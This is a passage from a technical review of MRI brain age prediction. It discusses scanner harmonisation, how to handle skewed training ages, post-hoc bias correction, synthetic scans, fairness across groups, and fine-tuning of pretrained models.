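Yu and colleagues compared harmonised and unharmonised data by cross-validation, in which a model trains on 90% of the people and predicts the ages of the other 10%, in rotation. For both sexes, the unharmonised data gave the lowest mean absolute error and the highest correlation. They used those data for the rest of their analysis.

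They also compared a single model for all ages with sets of models for successive 10-, 20-, 30- and 40-year age bands, and chose two models, one for ages 5 to 40 and one for ages 40 to 90. They then applied the final models to 2,101 other healthy people aged 8 to 80.

| Models | Tested on | MAE (years) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two age bands | Cross-validation | 3.55 | 0.79 |
| Two age bands | New sample | 5.28 | 0.68 |
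| Full age range | New sample | 8.52 | 0.86 |

An MAE of 8.52 years is poor for a model trained on every age from 5 to 90. The two-band models do better partly because choosing between them requires knowing the person's age, which alone rules out large errors. They also make predictions jump at age 40. If the average training ages were 20 and 60, and each model pulled its predictions a fifth of the way towards its own average, a man of 39 would be estimated at about 35 and a man of 41 at about 45.

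In random subsets of 200 to 6,000 people of one sex, accuracy stopped improving at about 1,600 participants. With this method and these 150 measurements, a large collection therefore gains little from adding more volunteers of the same kind. The subsets kept the age mix of the whole age band, so they don't show whether adding missing ages would help. Networks that read whole images may keep improving beyond 1,600 participants.

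The untreated data probably scored better because the site itself reveals age, although Yu and colleagues do not discuss this. A model that used the scanner shortcut from Dinsdale and colleagues' experiments would have scored well in cross-validation, because people from the same sites appear in both the training and the test data. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the shortcut does not need whole images, since cortical thickness alone was enough to identify Siemens scanners. Harmonisation removes that clue, so the score gets worse even if the model has become better at predicting age from the brain itself.

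The drop in accuracy on the new sample is consistent with this explanation, but ordinary differences in scanners and volunteers could also have caused it. Training all seven versions on some sites and comparing them on others would settle the question. Yu and colleagues tested only the unharmonised version on the new sample, so their results don't show whether it would have been the most accurate there.

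Harmonisation may also have been at a disadvantage because the training and test data were harmonised separately, to keep information from leaking between them. The test data included only a tenth of the people, so a small site might have contributed only a handful, and its estimated shift would have differed from the one in the training data.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Chen and colleagues report that both ComBat and CovBat reduced age-prediction error in ADNI. *Extensive Evaluation of Morphological Statistical Harmonization for Brain Age Prediction* (Lombardi, Amoroso and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work by Fortin's group in which ComBat did the same across four datasets. The mix of ages in each dataset may explain part of the disagreement. ADNI's volunteers are nearly all old, so a scan's site gives little information about age, and removing scanner differences mostly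 removes noise.

But an improvement after ComBat can also be misleading, because the correction uses people's true ages. If a site had scanned only one person and ComBat did not pool information across features, it would attribute that person's whole departure from the average to the scanner and replace the thickness with the value expected at that age. A model would then predict age very well without learning anything from the scan. The ADNI sites averaged only eight people each. Chen and colleagues checked their main results by estimating the correction on part of the data, and the results largely held, so this leak of age information probably accounts for only some of the gain.

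Lombardi and colleagues give another reason not to rank methods by accuracy alone. They predicted age in 654 autistic and non-autistic males aged 6 to 39 from 17 sites, using three methods. One applied ComBat while preserving age effects, one applied ComBat without preserving them, and one left the data uncorrected but gave the model the site number as an input. Two of the methods had similar accuracy but relied on different brain regions, especially in the autistic group.

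### How far apart can the ages be?

Kim, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging*, measured how quickly ComBat's results worsen as the groups scanned at different sites become less alike. They started with 358 people aged about 60 to 92 from two American studies of ageing, matched by age, sex and cognitive status. Their main diffusion MRI measure was fractional anisotropy, which reflects how strongly water in the white matter moves in one direction and which falls with age. They used ComBat's results on the full matched group as the standard, then drew smaller groups from it, varying the total number of people, the balance between the sites and the difference in mean age between them, from 0 to 10 years.

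ComBat counted as stable if, in at least half of the brain regions, the estimated effect of age stayed within one standard error of the reference estimate. That required more than about 162 people, or 252 for every region to pass, and sites whose mean ages differed by no more than two to four years, depending on the size of the group. Unequal numbers at the two sites barely affected the estimated effect of age but did disturb the estimated site scale.

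The thresholds may not transfer to other measurements, wider age ranges or more than two sites. The standard of comparison was also only ComBat's own estimate from more data, because the true scanner effect was unknown. Still, two to four years is far less than the 45 that separate students from UK Biobank volunteers.

The usual check did not detect when ComBat's estimates were unstable. ComBat's developers suggested plotting the estimates to see whether they follow the bell curves and related shapes that the method assumes. Kim and colleagues found that the assumptions held no worse when the estimates became unstable. In the smallest groups, where the errors were largest, the leftover noise looked closest to a bell curve. They recommend resampling instead, which means repeating the harmonisation on many random subsets to see how much the results change. In the two-site example, resampling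 would reveal the uncertainty from having too few people, but not a wrong assumption about the decades with no scans, because every subset would have the same gap.

### Refusing to harmonise

Bridgeford, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *When no answer is better than a wrong answer*, argue that harmonisation software should sometimes give no result. They define a site effect causally, as the difference that would appear if the same person had been scanned on another site's scanner. Data from separate groups of people can reveal that difference only if each kind of person had some chance of being scanned at each site, a condition statisticians call positivity. Where it fails, a regression still produces an estimate, but it does so by extending a curve to ages that one of the sites never scanned.

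Their alternative excludes people with no counterpart at another site, matches the rest by age, sex and other recorded characteristics, and estimates ComBat's correction from the matched group. Researchers can then apply the correction to other people of similar ages. If fewer than 30 people remain after matching, the software stops with an error.

In simulated data from two sites, with 1,000 people in each run, every method worked when the outcome changed linearly with age, however little the ages overlapped. When the relationship was curved, ComBat and ComBat-GAM both gave wrong estimates of the site effect unless the overlap was nearly perfect. With very little overlap, the sites differed about as much after correction as before, or more. The matched version stayed close to the best possible result. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) reports a similar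 pattern in simulated maps of brain connections, where methods that check for overlap did better whenever the overlap was incomplete.

The real data came from 27 studies of brain activity, with about 1,700 people. Bridgeford and colleagues compared all 351 pairs of studies and found that 242 of them (69%) were too poorly matched to estimate a site difference, even though they considered only age, sex and continent. A conventional test that adjusts for these characteristics detected a site difference in about a quarter of all pairs. The causal version detected a difference in two-thirds of the pairs that could be matched. When the conventional test found no difference, it was therefore often because the data could not show one.

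These studies measured connections between brain regions using functional MRI, so the 69% figure does not carry over to cortical thickness, although the argument still applies because it concerns who was scanned where. Matching cannot balance characteristics that nobody recorded, and the simulations involved one known covariate. On the real data, the matched method and ComBat found different sex differences, and the true differences were unknown, so there was no way to tell which method was right.

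Refusing to harmonise sites whose ages don't overlap also has a drawback for anyone trying to repair a skewed training set. If site A's scans stop at age 30 and site B's start at 65, no participants can be matched. Bridgeford and colleagues suggest analysing such sites separately and combining the conclusions. That suits a question like whether a disease thins the cortex, but not a brain age model, because training by site makes regression to the mean much stronger. The developer is left without a usable model for the missing ages because the data can't support one.

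### Scanning the same people on both machines

Scanning the same people on each machine removes most of the difficulty. These travelling subjects have the same ages, genes and schooling in both scanners, so the average difference between their paired scans estimates the scanner effect directly. In the example above, suppose the difference between a person's two thickness readings varies by 0.05 mm from one traveller to the next. Seven travellers would then be enough to estimate the scanner effect to within about 0.02 mm, the same precision that took 5,600 people with narrow age ranges. The estimate would also require no assumption about how the cortex thins between 30 and 65.

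Scanning a few volunteers in both London and Lagos would separate the effect of the scanner from that of the country. Researchers could measure the difference between the machines and subtract it. Any remaining difference would be between the people who took part, though it might still reflect who volunteers in each city.

Each person's scans need to be close together in time, because the brain changes over the years. Roca and colleagues checked their harmonised images using 75 people who were scanned on two machines within three months. Bridgeford and colleagues add that researchers should randomise the order of the visits or record people's state at each one, since even the time of day can affect some measurements.

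Travelling subjects cannot help correct every old dataset, because many of the scanners are gone. A correction also applies most safely to people similar to the travellers. Scanners differ in how they render the contrast between grey and white matter, and that contrast is different in babies, so a correction measured in 30-year-olds may be wrong for infants. Scanning travellers of several ages would test this, but few parents will take a sleeping baby to two scanners. The obstacles are smaller for young adults. UK Biobank still runs its identical scanners for repeat visits, and using them to scan a few dozen people in their twenties who already have scans from another study could link that study's younger volunteers to UK Biobank's older ones.

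## Can training or correction make a model depend less on the ages in its data?

Developers who cannot collect more scans can change how a model learns from the scans they have, or adjust its predictions afterwards. These methods can make errors more even across ages with few training scans. For ages with no training scans, they can only extrapolate from people of other ages, and few studies test the results.

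### Balanced sampling

The most direct change is to train on equal numbers of people of each age. Feng, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning*, gathered 10,158 scan sessions from 6,142 healthy people aged 18 to 97. Middle-aged people were scarce because many of the sources were studies of students or of Alzheimer's disease. The researchers divided the ages into bins, mostly five years wide, found the fewest people between 35 and 45, and used that number as the quota for every bin. For ages 35 to 45 and for 85 and over, they added repeat scans of the same people. In the other bins, they discarded people while keeping the mix of sites and sexes. This left 2,852 sessions from 2,694 people, a loss of 72% of the sessions and more than half of the people.

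They then compared three ways of training the same kind of network, using the 652 people of the Cam-CAN study as an outside test.

| Training data | People in the collection | MAE on Cam-CAN (years) | Errors across ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2,694 | 4.21 | Roughly even |
| Everyone, unweighted | 6,142 | 4.27 | Lower for young adults, who were plentiful |
| Everyone, with rare ages weighted up | 6,142 | 4.17 | More even than without weights |

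The networks' overall errors are practically the same. With 652 test subjects, chance alone would move each MAE by about 0.1 years, which is as large as the differences between the networks. Balancing mainly changed which people had the larger errors. Encouragingly, the network lost no measurable accuracy when its training set shrank by more than half, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that accuracy levelled off at about 1,600 people.

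Feng and colleagues had people of every adult age, but balancing UK Biobank could flatten its age distribution only between about 45 and 82, because a quota needs at least a few people in each age bin. In the simplified model described earlier, this would widen the spread of training ages from 7.5 to about 10.7 years and reduce the pull towards the mean. The predicted age of an average 25-year-old would fall from 37 to about 32, while the typical error among ordinary UK Biobank volunteers would rise only from 4.2 to 4.3 years. However, the calculation assumes that the age signal changes at a steady rate down to 25, and white matter and ventricle volume do not change steadily over that range.

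An even spread of ages in the training data also does not equalize errors between ethnic groups. Piçarra and Glocker (2023), in *Analysing race and sex bias in brain age prediction*, trained a network on 1,215 scans from Cam-CAN and IXI, which both cover nearly all of adulthood, and tested it on 42,786 UK Biobank participants. Error size differed significantly between Black and White participants, between Black and Asian participants, and between men and women. A sample that large can make even a small difference significant, so the result shows that gaps exist but not that they matter in practice.

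### Reweighting rare ages

Reweighting keeps every scan but makes errors on rare ages count for more during training. If each person i has a weight wᵢ, the network minimises

L = Σ wᵢ |predicted ageᵢ − true ageᵢ| / Σ wᵢ

Feng and colleagues weighted each person in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of people in that person's age bin, so that every bin contributes equally to the total.

Large weights amplify noise. For weights that are unrelated to the errors, the number of equally weighted scans that would give an equally precise average is

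effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If a training set has 950 people over 45 and 50 young adults, weighting the two groups to have equal influence makes each young adult count 19 times as much as each older person. This reduces the effective sample size from 1,000 to 190. One mislabelled age or blurred scan among the young adults can then distort training as much as 19 among the older group. With only five young adults, the effective sample size would be about 20. Discarding older people until the groups were equal would be worse, leaving 100 scans in the first case and 10 in the second. Weighting cannot help if the training set has no young adults.

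Feng and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how such weights affect deep networks, although the statistical theory for simpler models is well established. A likely reason is that a large network can fit nearly every training scan closely, and once the error on a scan is close to zero, multiplying it by 19 changes little. The small gain from weighting on Cam-CAN neither confirms nor refutes this explanation.

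### Correcting predictions afterwards

Post-hoc correction leaves the model alone and adjusts its output. Take the earlier example of a model trained on people with a mean age of 64, whose predictions follow the line

average prediction = 0.69 × age + 19.7

In this model, regression to the mean gives an average 25-year-old a predicted age of 37. Subtracting 19.7 and dividing by 0.69 corrects this to 25, but the division also magnifies everything else in the prediction. Individual scans differ from what is typical for their age by a standard deviation of 5 years. Regression to the mean had shrunk those differences to about 3.5 years, and dividing by 0.69 restores them to 5. The correction therefore makes the average prediction right but individual predictions noisier.

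A common variant adds an offset that depends on the person's true age:

corrected prediction = prediction + age − (0.69 × age + 19.7)

The offset is −12 years for every 25-year-old, whatever their scan looks like. If a person's scan looks e years older than is typical, dividing out the slope gives a corrected gap of e, while using the offset gives 0.69e.

| Method | Average 25-year-old | 25-year-old whose scan reads 5 years too old | Typical error among people of the training ages (years) | Needs the true age |
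|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37 | 40.4 | 4.2 | No |
| Dividing out the slope | 25 | 30 | 5.0 | No |
| Adding an offset | 25 | 28.5 | 3.5 | Yes |

The offset method's corrected gaps are the other method's gaps multiplied by 0.69, so it looks the most accurate even though both methods rank people in the same order and neither adds information beyond the scan. The multiplier is smaller for weaker models, which explains why de Lange and colleagues' worst models improved most after correction.

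Both methods fit a line to people whose ages are known, and that line may not hold outside their age range. The ventricle-only model described earlier predicts about 40 for both a 5-year-old and a 30-year-old, so dividing out the slope would assign both an age of 30.

In *Brain age gap, dementia risk factors and cognition in middle age*, Stefaniak, Mak and colleagues (2024) applied a public brain age model to 552 healthy people aged 40 to 59, recruited in Britain and Ireland for dementia research. They used ComBat to remove site differences from the predicted ages, then applied the offset. They fitted the offset line on nine-tenths of the group at a time and used it to correct the remaining tenth, so that no one was corrected with a line fitted to their own data.

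The corrections moved the median gap from −2.0 to −0.2 years and removed the small correlation between gap and age. They did not reduce the spread, as the middle half of the gaps covered 7.8 years before the corrections and 8.1 years after. The link with high blood pressure also hardly changed, at 2.3 extra years before and 2.2 after.

The correction may also have removed a real difference. Stefaniak and colleagues suggest that the volunteers' brains looked young because unusually healthy people had volunteered. A correction fitted to the volunteers sets their average gap close to zero whether the model or their good health caused it. A hospital in another country would get the same result if it fitted the correction to its own patients. To keep a group's real difference, the correction has to be fitted to a comparable reference group, and for a missing age or population there usually isn't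 one.

Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce compared four public models, of which only BrainAgeNeXt has a built-in linear correction. Among the Canadian volunteers, the gap between its predicted age and true age hardly changed with age (+0.02 years per year of age), while ENIGMA's fell by 0.85 years per year. BrainAgeNeXt still underestimated age in six of the seven decades of age they examined, which they attribute to the correction together with its mostly young training set. They trace the correction to a scheme by Beheshti and colleagues that computes the adjustment from the person's true age. If BrainAgeNeXt uses the scheme in that form, part of its low error comes from the true age rather than the scans. Aguzin Parrilli and Belzunce also warn that removing age trends can remove signs of disease. When patients are older than controls, fitting one line to both groups counts some of the effect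 of disease as an effect of age.

### Training on images with random contrast

SynthSeg, the segmentation tool that worked on most infants once researchers rescaled and cropped their scans, was trained on artificial images with random brightness. *SynthBA* (Puglisi, Rondinella and colleagues, 2024) adapted this method to estimate brain age. The researchers took scans of 4,105 healthy people aged 6 to 95 and used SynthSeg to turn them into maps of 32 brain regions. At each training step, their software rotates and shifts a map, gives each region a random brightness, adds the kind of uneven shading that scanners produce, and blurs the image to a random resolution. The network learns to predict the person's age from this artificial image. Because brightness carries no reliable information, the network has to rely on shape. The researchers also sampled people evenly from five-year age bins, because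 the ages clustered around 25 and 74.

Puglisi and colleagues had to leave out the step in which SynthSeg stretches, shrinks and warps the maps. These changes work for segmentation because the correct outline changes along with the image. The age label stays the same, so widening the ventricles of a 30-year-old produces a brain that resembles an older person's but is still labeled 30. They therefore allowed only rotation and shifting. This means a brain-age model can't be exposed to shapes missing from its training data in the way a segmentation network can, because it uses shape to estimate age.

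They tested the models on healthy volunteers from OASIS-3, an American study whose data they had kept out of training. The test included T1-weighted scans and two kinds of coarser, hospital-type scans: T2-weighted, in which fluid is bright, and FLAIR, which suppresses the signal from fluid.

| Model | MAE on T1-weighted (years) | MAE on T2-weighted (years) | MAE on FLAIR (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
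| SynthBA, random contrasts resembling real scans | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| SynthBA, completely random contrasts | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Earlier public model, fine-tuned on the same T1-weighted scans | 4.3 | 30.8 | 7.5 |
| Network trained on the same real T1-weighted scans to resist site differences | 4.1 | 11.3 | 5.9 |

Training with random contrast increases the error by a few months on the scans that ordinary models are designed for, but prevents very large errors on others. The volunteers' ages had a standard deviation of about 9 years, so guessing the average age for everyone would have given an MAE of about 7 years. Three of the errors in the lower two rows are larger than that.

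These results don't show how SynthBA performs at ages missing from its training data. The volunteers averaged 68, well inside the training range, and every brain shape used in training came from a real person of the stated age. Without maps from 25-year-olds, SynthBA would have had no more information about their anatomy than any other model trained without them.

The method can help indirectly, by making it safer to add young people scanned elsewhere. A network cannot recognise a machine by its contrast if every training image has an invented contrast. Some scanner information would survive because the maps come from real scans, so if a machine makes the cortex look thinner, the map will show a thinner cortex. Avci and colleagues could still often identify the scanner from images that kept only the anatomy. SynthSeg's maps are also less reliable in young children, and a network trained on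 them would treat the errors as features of childhood.

### Removing site or group information

The unlearning that Dinsdale and colleagues tested is a form of adversarial training, which attacks the scanner shortcut directly by making a site classifier fail. A related method replaces the classifier with a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × dependence between features and site

*Parkinson's Disease Recognition Using Decorrelated Convolutional Neural Networks* applies this method to functional MRI, which records brain activity. A λ of zero gives ordinary training, and very high values make training unstable and classification poor. The best value varies with the network and the difficulty of the task, so developers have to find it by trial. Each training step estimates the dependence from only one batch of scans, so larger batches make the penalty steadier.

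As in harmonisation, the harder problem is that site and age are often linked. In the earlier example of students averaging 22 on one machine and older adults averaging 64 on another, age alone identifies the site in more than 999 cases out of 1,000. If the network's features contain no information about site, they cannot distinguish a 22-year-old from a 64-year-old. With a strong enough penalty, the network could at best rank people by age within each site.

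A better target is features that carry no information about site among people of the same age. Dinsdale and colleagues approximated this by limiting unlearning to the ages that the sites shared. The same applies to removing information about ethnicity. If one group in the training data is older or more often ill, penalising group information also penalises the signs of age or illness, unless the comparison is between people of the same age and diagnosis.

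### Generating scans for missing ages

Another way to fill a gap is to generate artificial scans of the scarce ages. Danese, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowLet*, trained a generator on scans of healthy people aged 5.9 to 95.5. Given an age, it turns random noise into a 3D brain image in about ten steps. Most of the training scans came from OpenBHB, a collection with a mean age of 25, so older adults were scarce, the reverse of UK Biobank. To cover them, the researchers first added 1,810 real scans from ADNI and OASIS-3.

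They then generated 3,000 scans spread across the whole age range, added them to the real ones and trained a brain age network on the mixture. The table gives the network's errors on real people aged 44 and over.

| Training data | MAE on OpenBHB (years) | MAE on the Dallas Lifespan Brain Study (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans only | 4.91 | 6.38 |
| Real scans plus FlowLet scans | 4.01 | 5.24 |
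| Real scans plus FlowLet scans made without an age input | 5.65 | 5.97 |
| Real scans plus scans from BrainSynth, an earlier generator | 4.16 | 5.55 |

The Dallas result is the better evidence because that study's data were not used in training and cover later adulthood well. The OpenBHB test set had only 35 people aged 40 to 55 and 17 aged 65 to 80. A gain of more than a year on an outside dataset is substantial, but two details make its cause uncertain.

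When Danese and colleagues used 200 steps instead of ten, the images scored about the same for quality, but the OpenBHB error was 4.80 years, nearly as high as with real scans alone. Much of the 0.9-year gain on OpenBHB may therefore come from chance differences between training runs or from the small test set. The researchers also made scans without an age input and labelled them with ages drawn at random from the training distribution. These labels had nothing to do with the anatomy, yet the error on the Dallas volunteers still fell by 0.4 years. Randomly labelled scans from another generator lowered it by 0.6 years. Part of the benefit on the Dallas data must therefore come from something other than realistic ageing, perhaps from making it harder for the network to memorise its training scans. With real scans only, the network's test error was more than four times its training error of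 1.15 years.

Spreading 3,000 artificial scans over all ages rebalances the training set, and the researchers also did not test whether balancing or reweighting the real scans would have worked as well.

A generator cannot supply anatomy that is absent from its data, because everything in its images comes from the training scans and random noise. FlowLet rescales age so that the youngest person in its data is 0 and the oldest is 1. A version trained on UK Biobank scans from ages 44 to 83 would receive an age of 25 as −0.49, which is outside its training range. It might produce a somewhat fuller version of a 44-year-old's brain, but nothing in its data would show that white matter is still growing at 25. An age-prediction network trained on such scans would learn the generator's extrapolation as if it were fact. Generated scans are easier to justify for ages that have some real examples, where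 the generator can also use patterns learned from neighbouring ages.

Even there, the finest detail is weaker than in real scans, with about half as much energy at the highest frequencies. That could matter for the cortex, which is only a few millimetres thick. Danese and colleagues controlled only age, not sex or disease, and say that fairness across demographic groups and possible leaks of private data still need checking.

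### Does careful training remove the gaps?

Special remedies may be less necessary if ordinary good practice removes most performance gaps between groups. Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) made this case for diagnosis in *Bias in machine learning models can be significantly mitigated by careful training*. They trained classifiers for Alzheimer's disease, schizophrenia and autism on measurements from T1-weighted scans. A simple network without careful preparation reached AUCs of 0.92, 0.81 and 0.57, respectively, but performance differed between subgroups. For example, the AUC was lower for people over 80 in the Alzheimer's data and for people under 20 in the autism data, although neither was the smallest group.

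The researchers then prepared the measurements more carefully, for instance by transforming skewed ones and marking missing values. They also searched systematically for good model settings and combined several models, but did not use harmonisation. The AUCs rose slightly, to 0.94, 0.81 and 0.63, and the differences between subgroups by sex, age, race and study were no longer statistically significant. Preparing the measurements without the settings search also removed the significant differences but gave lower AUCs.

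The evidence on ethnicity is weaker than the title implies. The carelessly trained network had shown no significant racial gap for Alzheimer's disease or schizophrenia, so careful training had no significant gap to remove. Only 1.5% of the people in the Alzheimer's data were Asian American. With five test sets per comparison, a nonsignificant result is also weak evidence of equality. After the Alzheimer's network was retrained with the better preparation, its sex and age gaps had p-values of 0.09 and 0.38, but both effect sizes were still large by the usual thresholds. In schizophrenia, a significant gap between studies remained. The test sets came from the same studies as the training data, so every age group tested had also been in training. The results therefore support careful preparation as a way to even out performance across ages that a model has seen, but they don't show whether it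 helps with ages missing from the training data.

Holm and colleagues responded with a letter warning against fixed measures of fairness. In *Reply to Holm et al*, Wang, Chaudhari and Davatzikos (2023) agreed that the choice of measure depends on the context. They stressed that they had claimed to reduce bias, not eliminate it, and only for the three diseases.

Later tests of diagnostic models have had mixed results. King (2025), in *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, trained two kinds of image network on several datasets and found that they used race and sex as shortcuts when diagnosing Alzheimer's disease. *Advancing fair and explainable machine learning for neuroimaging dementia pattern classification* reports a more direct test of the remedies, using 6,676 people for the main analysis and 2,331 from other studies. Gaps between racial and ethnic groups persisted after the researchers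 balanced the group sizes, matched the groups demographically and harmonised the data with ComBat-GAM. Models tended to work best in the group that supplied their training data. Their sensitivity (the share of patients detected) and specificity (the share of healthy people correctly cleared) shifted when they were applied to another group.

Training only on the disadvantaged group may not close the accuracy gap. In *Cross-ethnicity/race generalization failure of behavioral prediction from resting-state functional connectivity*, models that predicted behaviour from functional MRI did better for African Americans when trained only on African Americans than when trained on White Americans or an equal mixture of the two groups. Predictions for African Americans were still less accurate than those for White Americans. Functional MRI differs from T1-weighted scans, so this result may not apply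 to them.

By contrast, *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) reports broadly similar AUCs across age, sex and race for four conditions, including dementia, in patients of a New York hospital system. The main differences were between scanner makers, on T2-weighted and FLAIR scans.

Similar AUCs across ages do not guarantee similar error rates when a clinic applies one cut-off to everyone. Suppose a dementia score averages 0 in healthy 60-year-olds and 0.8 in healthy 85-year-olds, and patients score 2 points higher on average than healthy people of the same age. If the standard deviation is 1 in every group, the AUC is 0.92 at both ages. With a single cut-off of 1, the test wrongly flags 16% of healthy 60-year-olds and 42% of healthy 85-year-olds, and detects 84% of the younger patients and 96% of the older ones.

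Wang and colleagues' careful models also had smaller gaps on measures that depend on decisions. But *A4-MR* (2026), which compared several pretrained brain MRI models on people under 70 and people of 70 or over, found that a shared cut-off was not age-neutral for any of them. It recommends taking age into account when setting the cut-off. To do that, a hospital needs scans of both patients and healthy people in each age group, including the ages missing from the training data.

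## Do fine-tuning and large pretrained models close the gap?

A hospital can fine-tune a model for a group missing from its training data by continuing to train it on scans of that group, along with the people's true ages. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned Pyment to get accurate age predictions for the Singaporean children. With large pretrained models, one team trains a network on as many scans as it can collect, and other teams fine-tune it for their own patients and tasks.

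### Which weights change

Most of a network's weights sit in the encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features. A small last layer, the head, turns the features into an answer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A generalizable structural brain MRI foundation model via dual-priority federated pretraining*, describe a model called BrainFedFM whose encoder reduces a scan to 320 features. Estimating age from them takes 321 further weights, one for each feature f and a constant b:

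predicted age = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₂₀f₃₂₀ + b

The full network used in pretraining has about 102 million weights.

Fine-tuning starts from the encoder's existing weights. If the task is new, the developer replaces the head with one whose weights are random; a brain age model can keep its old head. The network then estimates the ages of a few local scans, and software calculates how the error would change with each weight (the gradient). Every weight moves a little in the direction that lowers the error. In the simplest version,

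new weight = old weight − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The BrainFedFM team used a very small rate, 0.00001, so that a few hundred scans would not overwrite what the encoder had already learned. They made 15 or 25 passes through the local scans for their brain age tests and kept the version that did best on separate validation scans.

Another option is to freeze the encoder and train only the head, which needs less computing and fewer scans but leaves the features unchanged. If a four-year-old and a ten-year-old have nearly the same features, no choice of the head's 321 weights can tell them apart. The Singapore network came to rely on different brain regions after fine-tuning on children, so a new head alone would probably not have been enough. On a different task, telling people with multiple sclerosis from healthy people, BrainFedFM's balanced accuracy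 was 84% when all the weights could change and 76% when nearly all of the encoder was frozen.

### How many local scans, and how to test the result

The number of scans needed depends on what has to change. Suppose a model overestimates everyone's age in a group by the same amount, and individual errors have a standard deviation of 4 years. Averaging the errors of 16 healthy people then estimates the offset to within about a year (4/√16), and 100 people narrow that to about 0.4 years. Correcting the slope also requires a wide spread of ages. Teaching the encoder new features takes many more scans, especially when the model predicts age. One newborn's scan gives a network that maps nerve fibres many thousands of voxels to learn from, but gives a brain age network only one age. This may be why one or two scans were enough to help in the nerve fibre work. The Singapore researchers had scans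 from 678 children.

Teams with few scans usually test their models by cross-validation, which can make the models look more accurate than they are. If a woman's scan at 70 is in the training portion and her scan at 72 is in the test portion, a network that recognises her brain can guess her age to within two years without having learned anything about ageing. All of a person's scans therefore have to stay on the same side of the split. Trying many settings and reporting the best can also make the error look too small. If chance moves each cross-validated error by about 0.2 years, the best of twenty equally good settings will look nearly 0.4 years better than it really is.

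The BrainFedFM team avoided the second problem by setting aside a fifth of every dataset for the final test, but each dataset's test scans still came from the same study as its training scans. The fine-tuned model classified participants in ADNI's fourth phase as healthy or as having mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease with a balanced accuracy of 98.5%. Doctors diagnose mild cognitive impairment mainly from tests of memory and thinking, and many people who have it have unremarkable scans, so a nearly perfect score from anatomy alone is hard to believe. The test set had only 84 scans, and the model may have relied on differences in scanner or clinic between the groups. Testing it on scans from another hospital would expose this.

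### What fine-tuning loses

A model fine-tuned on children may lose accuracy on 70-year-olds, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Cheng and colleagues avoided this by fine-tuning separate copies of Pyment for children and for older adults.

Mamalakis, Jimenez-Mesa and colleagues (2026), in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain imaging*, measured forgetting as a model was trained on one collection after another. Their model, Alcmaeon, was trained without labels on more than 425,000 MRI volumes and maps derived from them. Training started with UK Biobank, followed by healthy ageing, neurodegenerative disease, developmental and psychiatric studies, and finally adult brain tumours. After each stage, the researchers measured, in decibels, how well the model could still reconstruct images from the earlier collections. A loss of 10 decibels means the average squared error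 has grown tenfold.

With ordinary continued training, the largest loss was 5.9 decibels, or nearly four times the squared error. An established remedy that discourages changes to important weights did worse, losing 10.2 decibels. The team's own method, which freezes the parts of the network that mattered most for earlier collections and trains the rest, lost almost nothing (0.03 decibels). However, it scored lower than ordinary training on a measure of structural similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The scores were 0.81 against 0.83, and 0.69 against 0.80 when the network took in two images at a time. The worst forgetting followed training on scans of tumours, which distort anatomy far more than a change of age does. These figures measure the quality of rebuilt images, so they show that forgetting can be severe, but not how many years of error it would add to a brain age model.

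A simpler protection is to mix old training examples in with the new ones. Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) did this in *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* when they trained a hospital model, Neuro-VL, to compare a patient's scans over time. Half of the training examples came from the model's original task, and its performance on that task stayed about the same. A hospital usually can't do this with a public brain age model, because the download includes the weights but not the scans used to train it.

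Fine-tuned copies also put groups on different scales. Fine-tuning on local people sets their average gap close to zero, even if illness has made their brains look older. A correction fitted to a hospital's own patients does the same. The errors of the fine-tuned Singapore networks imply that gaps have a standard deviation of about 0.8 years in children and 4 years in older adults, so a gap of +1.5 years would be unusual in a child but not in a 70-year-old. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation for that person's group makes individuals easier to compare, but it does not restore the lost difference between the groups' averages.

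### A model built for ages 3 to 30

Developers can also build a model for young people from the start. For *Diffusion deep learning for brain age prediction and longitudinal tracking in children*, Zapaishchykova, Tak and colleagues (2024) gathered 32,851 T1-weighted scans of healthy people aged 3 to 30 from 16 datasets and released a model called AgeDiffuse. The name refers to a technique used in image generators, not to diffusion MRI. During training, software adds random noise to a person's true age, and the network learns to remove it using the scan and two rough age estimates, one from the whole image and one from its most informative parts. To estimate age from a new scan, the network starts with random noise and removes it in steps until an age is left. The researchers trained five networks, each on a horizontal slice at a different height in the brain. They discarded any estimate more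 than a standard deviation from the average of the five and averaged the rest.

They limited the training data to 100 scans for each year of age so that no age would dominate. (The training set had 4,549 people, but 28 ages at 100 scans each would allow only 2,800, so the limit probably applied to each dataset separately.) They also never split a dataset between training and testing. On 583 people from five outside datasets, the mean absolute error was 2.78 years, compared with 3.19 for a network that uses the whole 3D image and 4.07 for one that uses a single slice. The reported errors of earlier models for children were lower, at 1.01 years for ages 6 to 18 and 1.57 for ages 6 to 20, but they came from cross-validation within the models' own datasets and covered narrower age ranges.

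On a second group of 27,719 scans from three datasets, the error was 1.97 years. Most of these scans almost certainly come from the ABCD study, by far the largest of the 16 datasets, which scanned adolescents aged about 8 to 16. If ages were spread evenly over that range, guessing 12 for everyone would give an error of 2.0 years, so the low figure is weak evidence that the model can tell a 10-year-old from a 13-year-old. Better evidence comes from 1,492 ABCD participants scanned three times, about two years apart. Their estimated ages rose from visit to visit, though the estimates were slightly too low.

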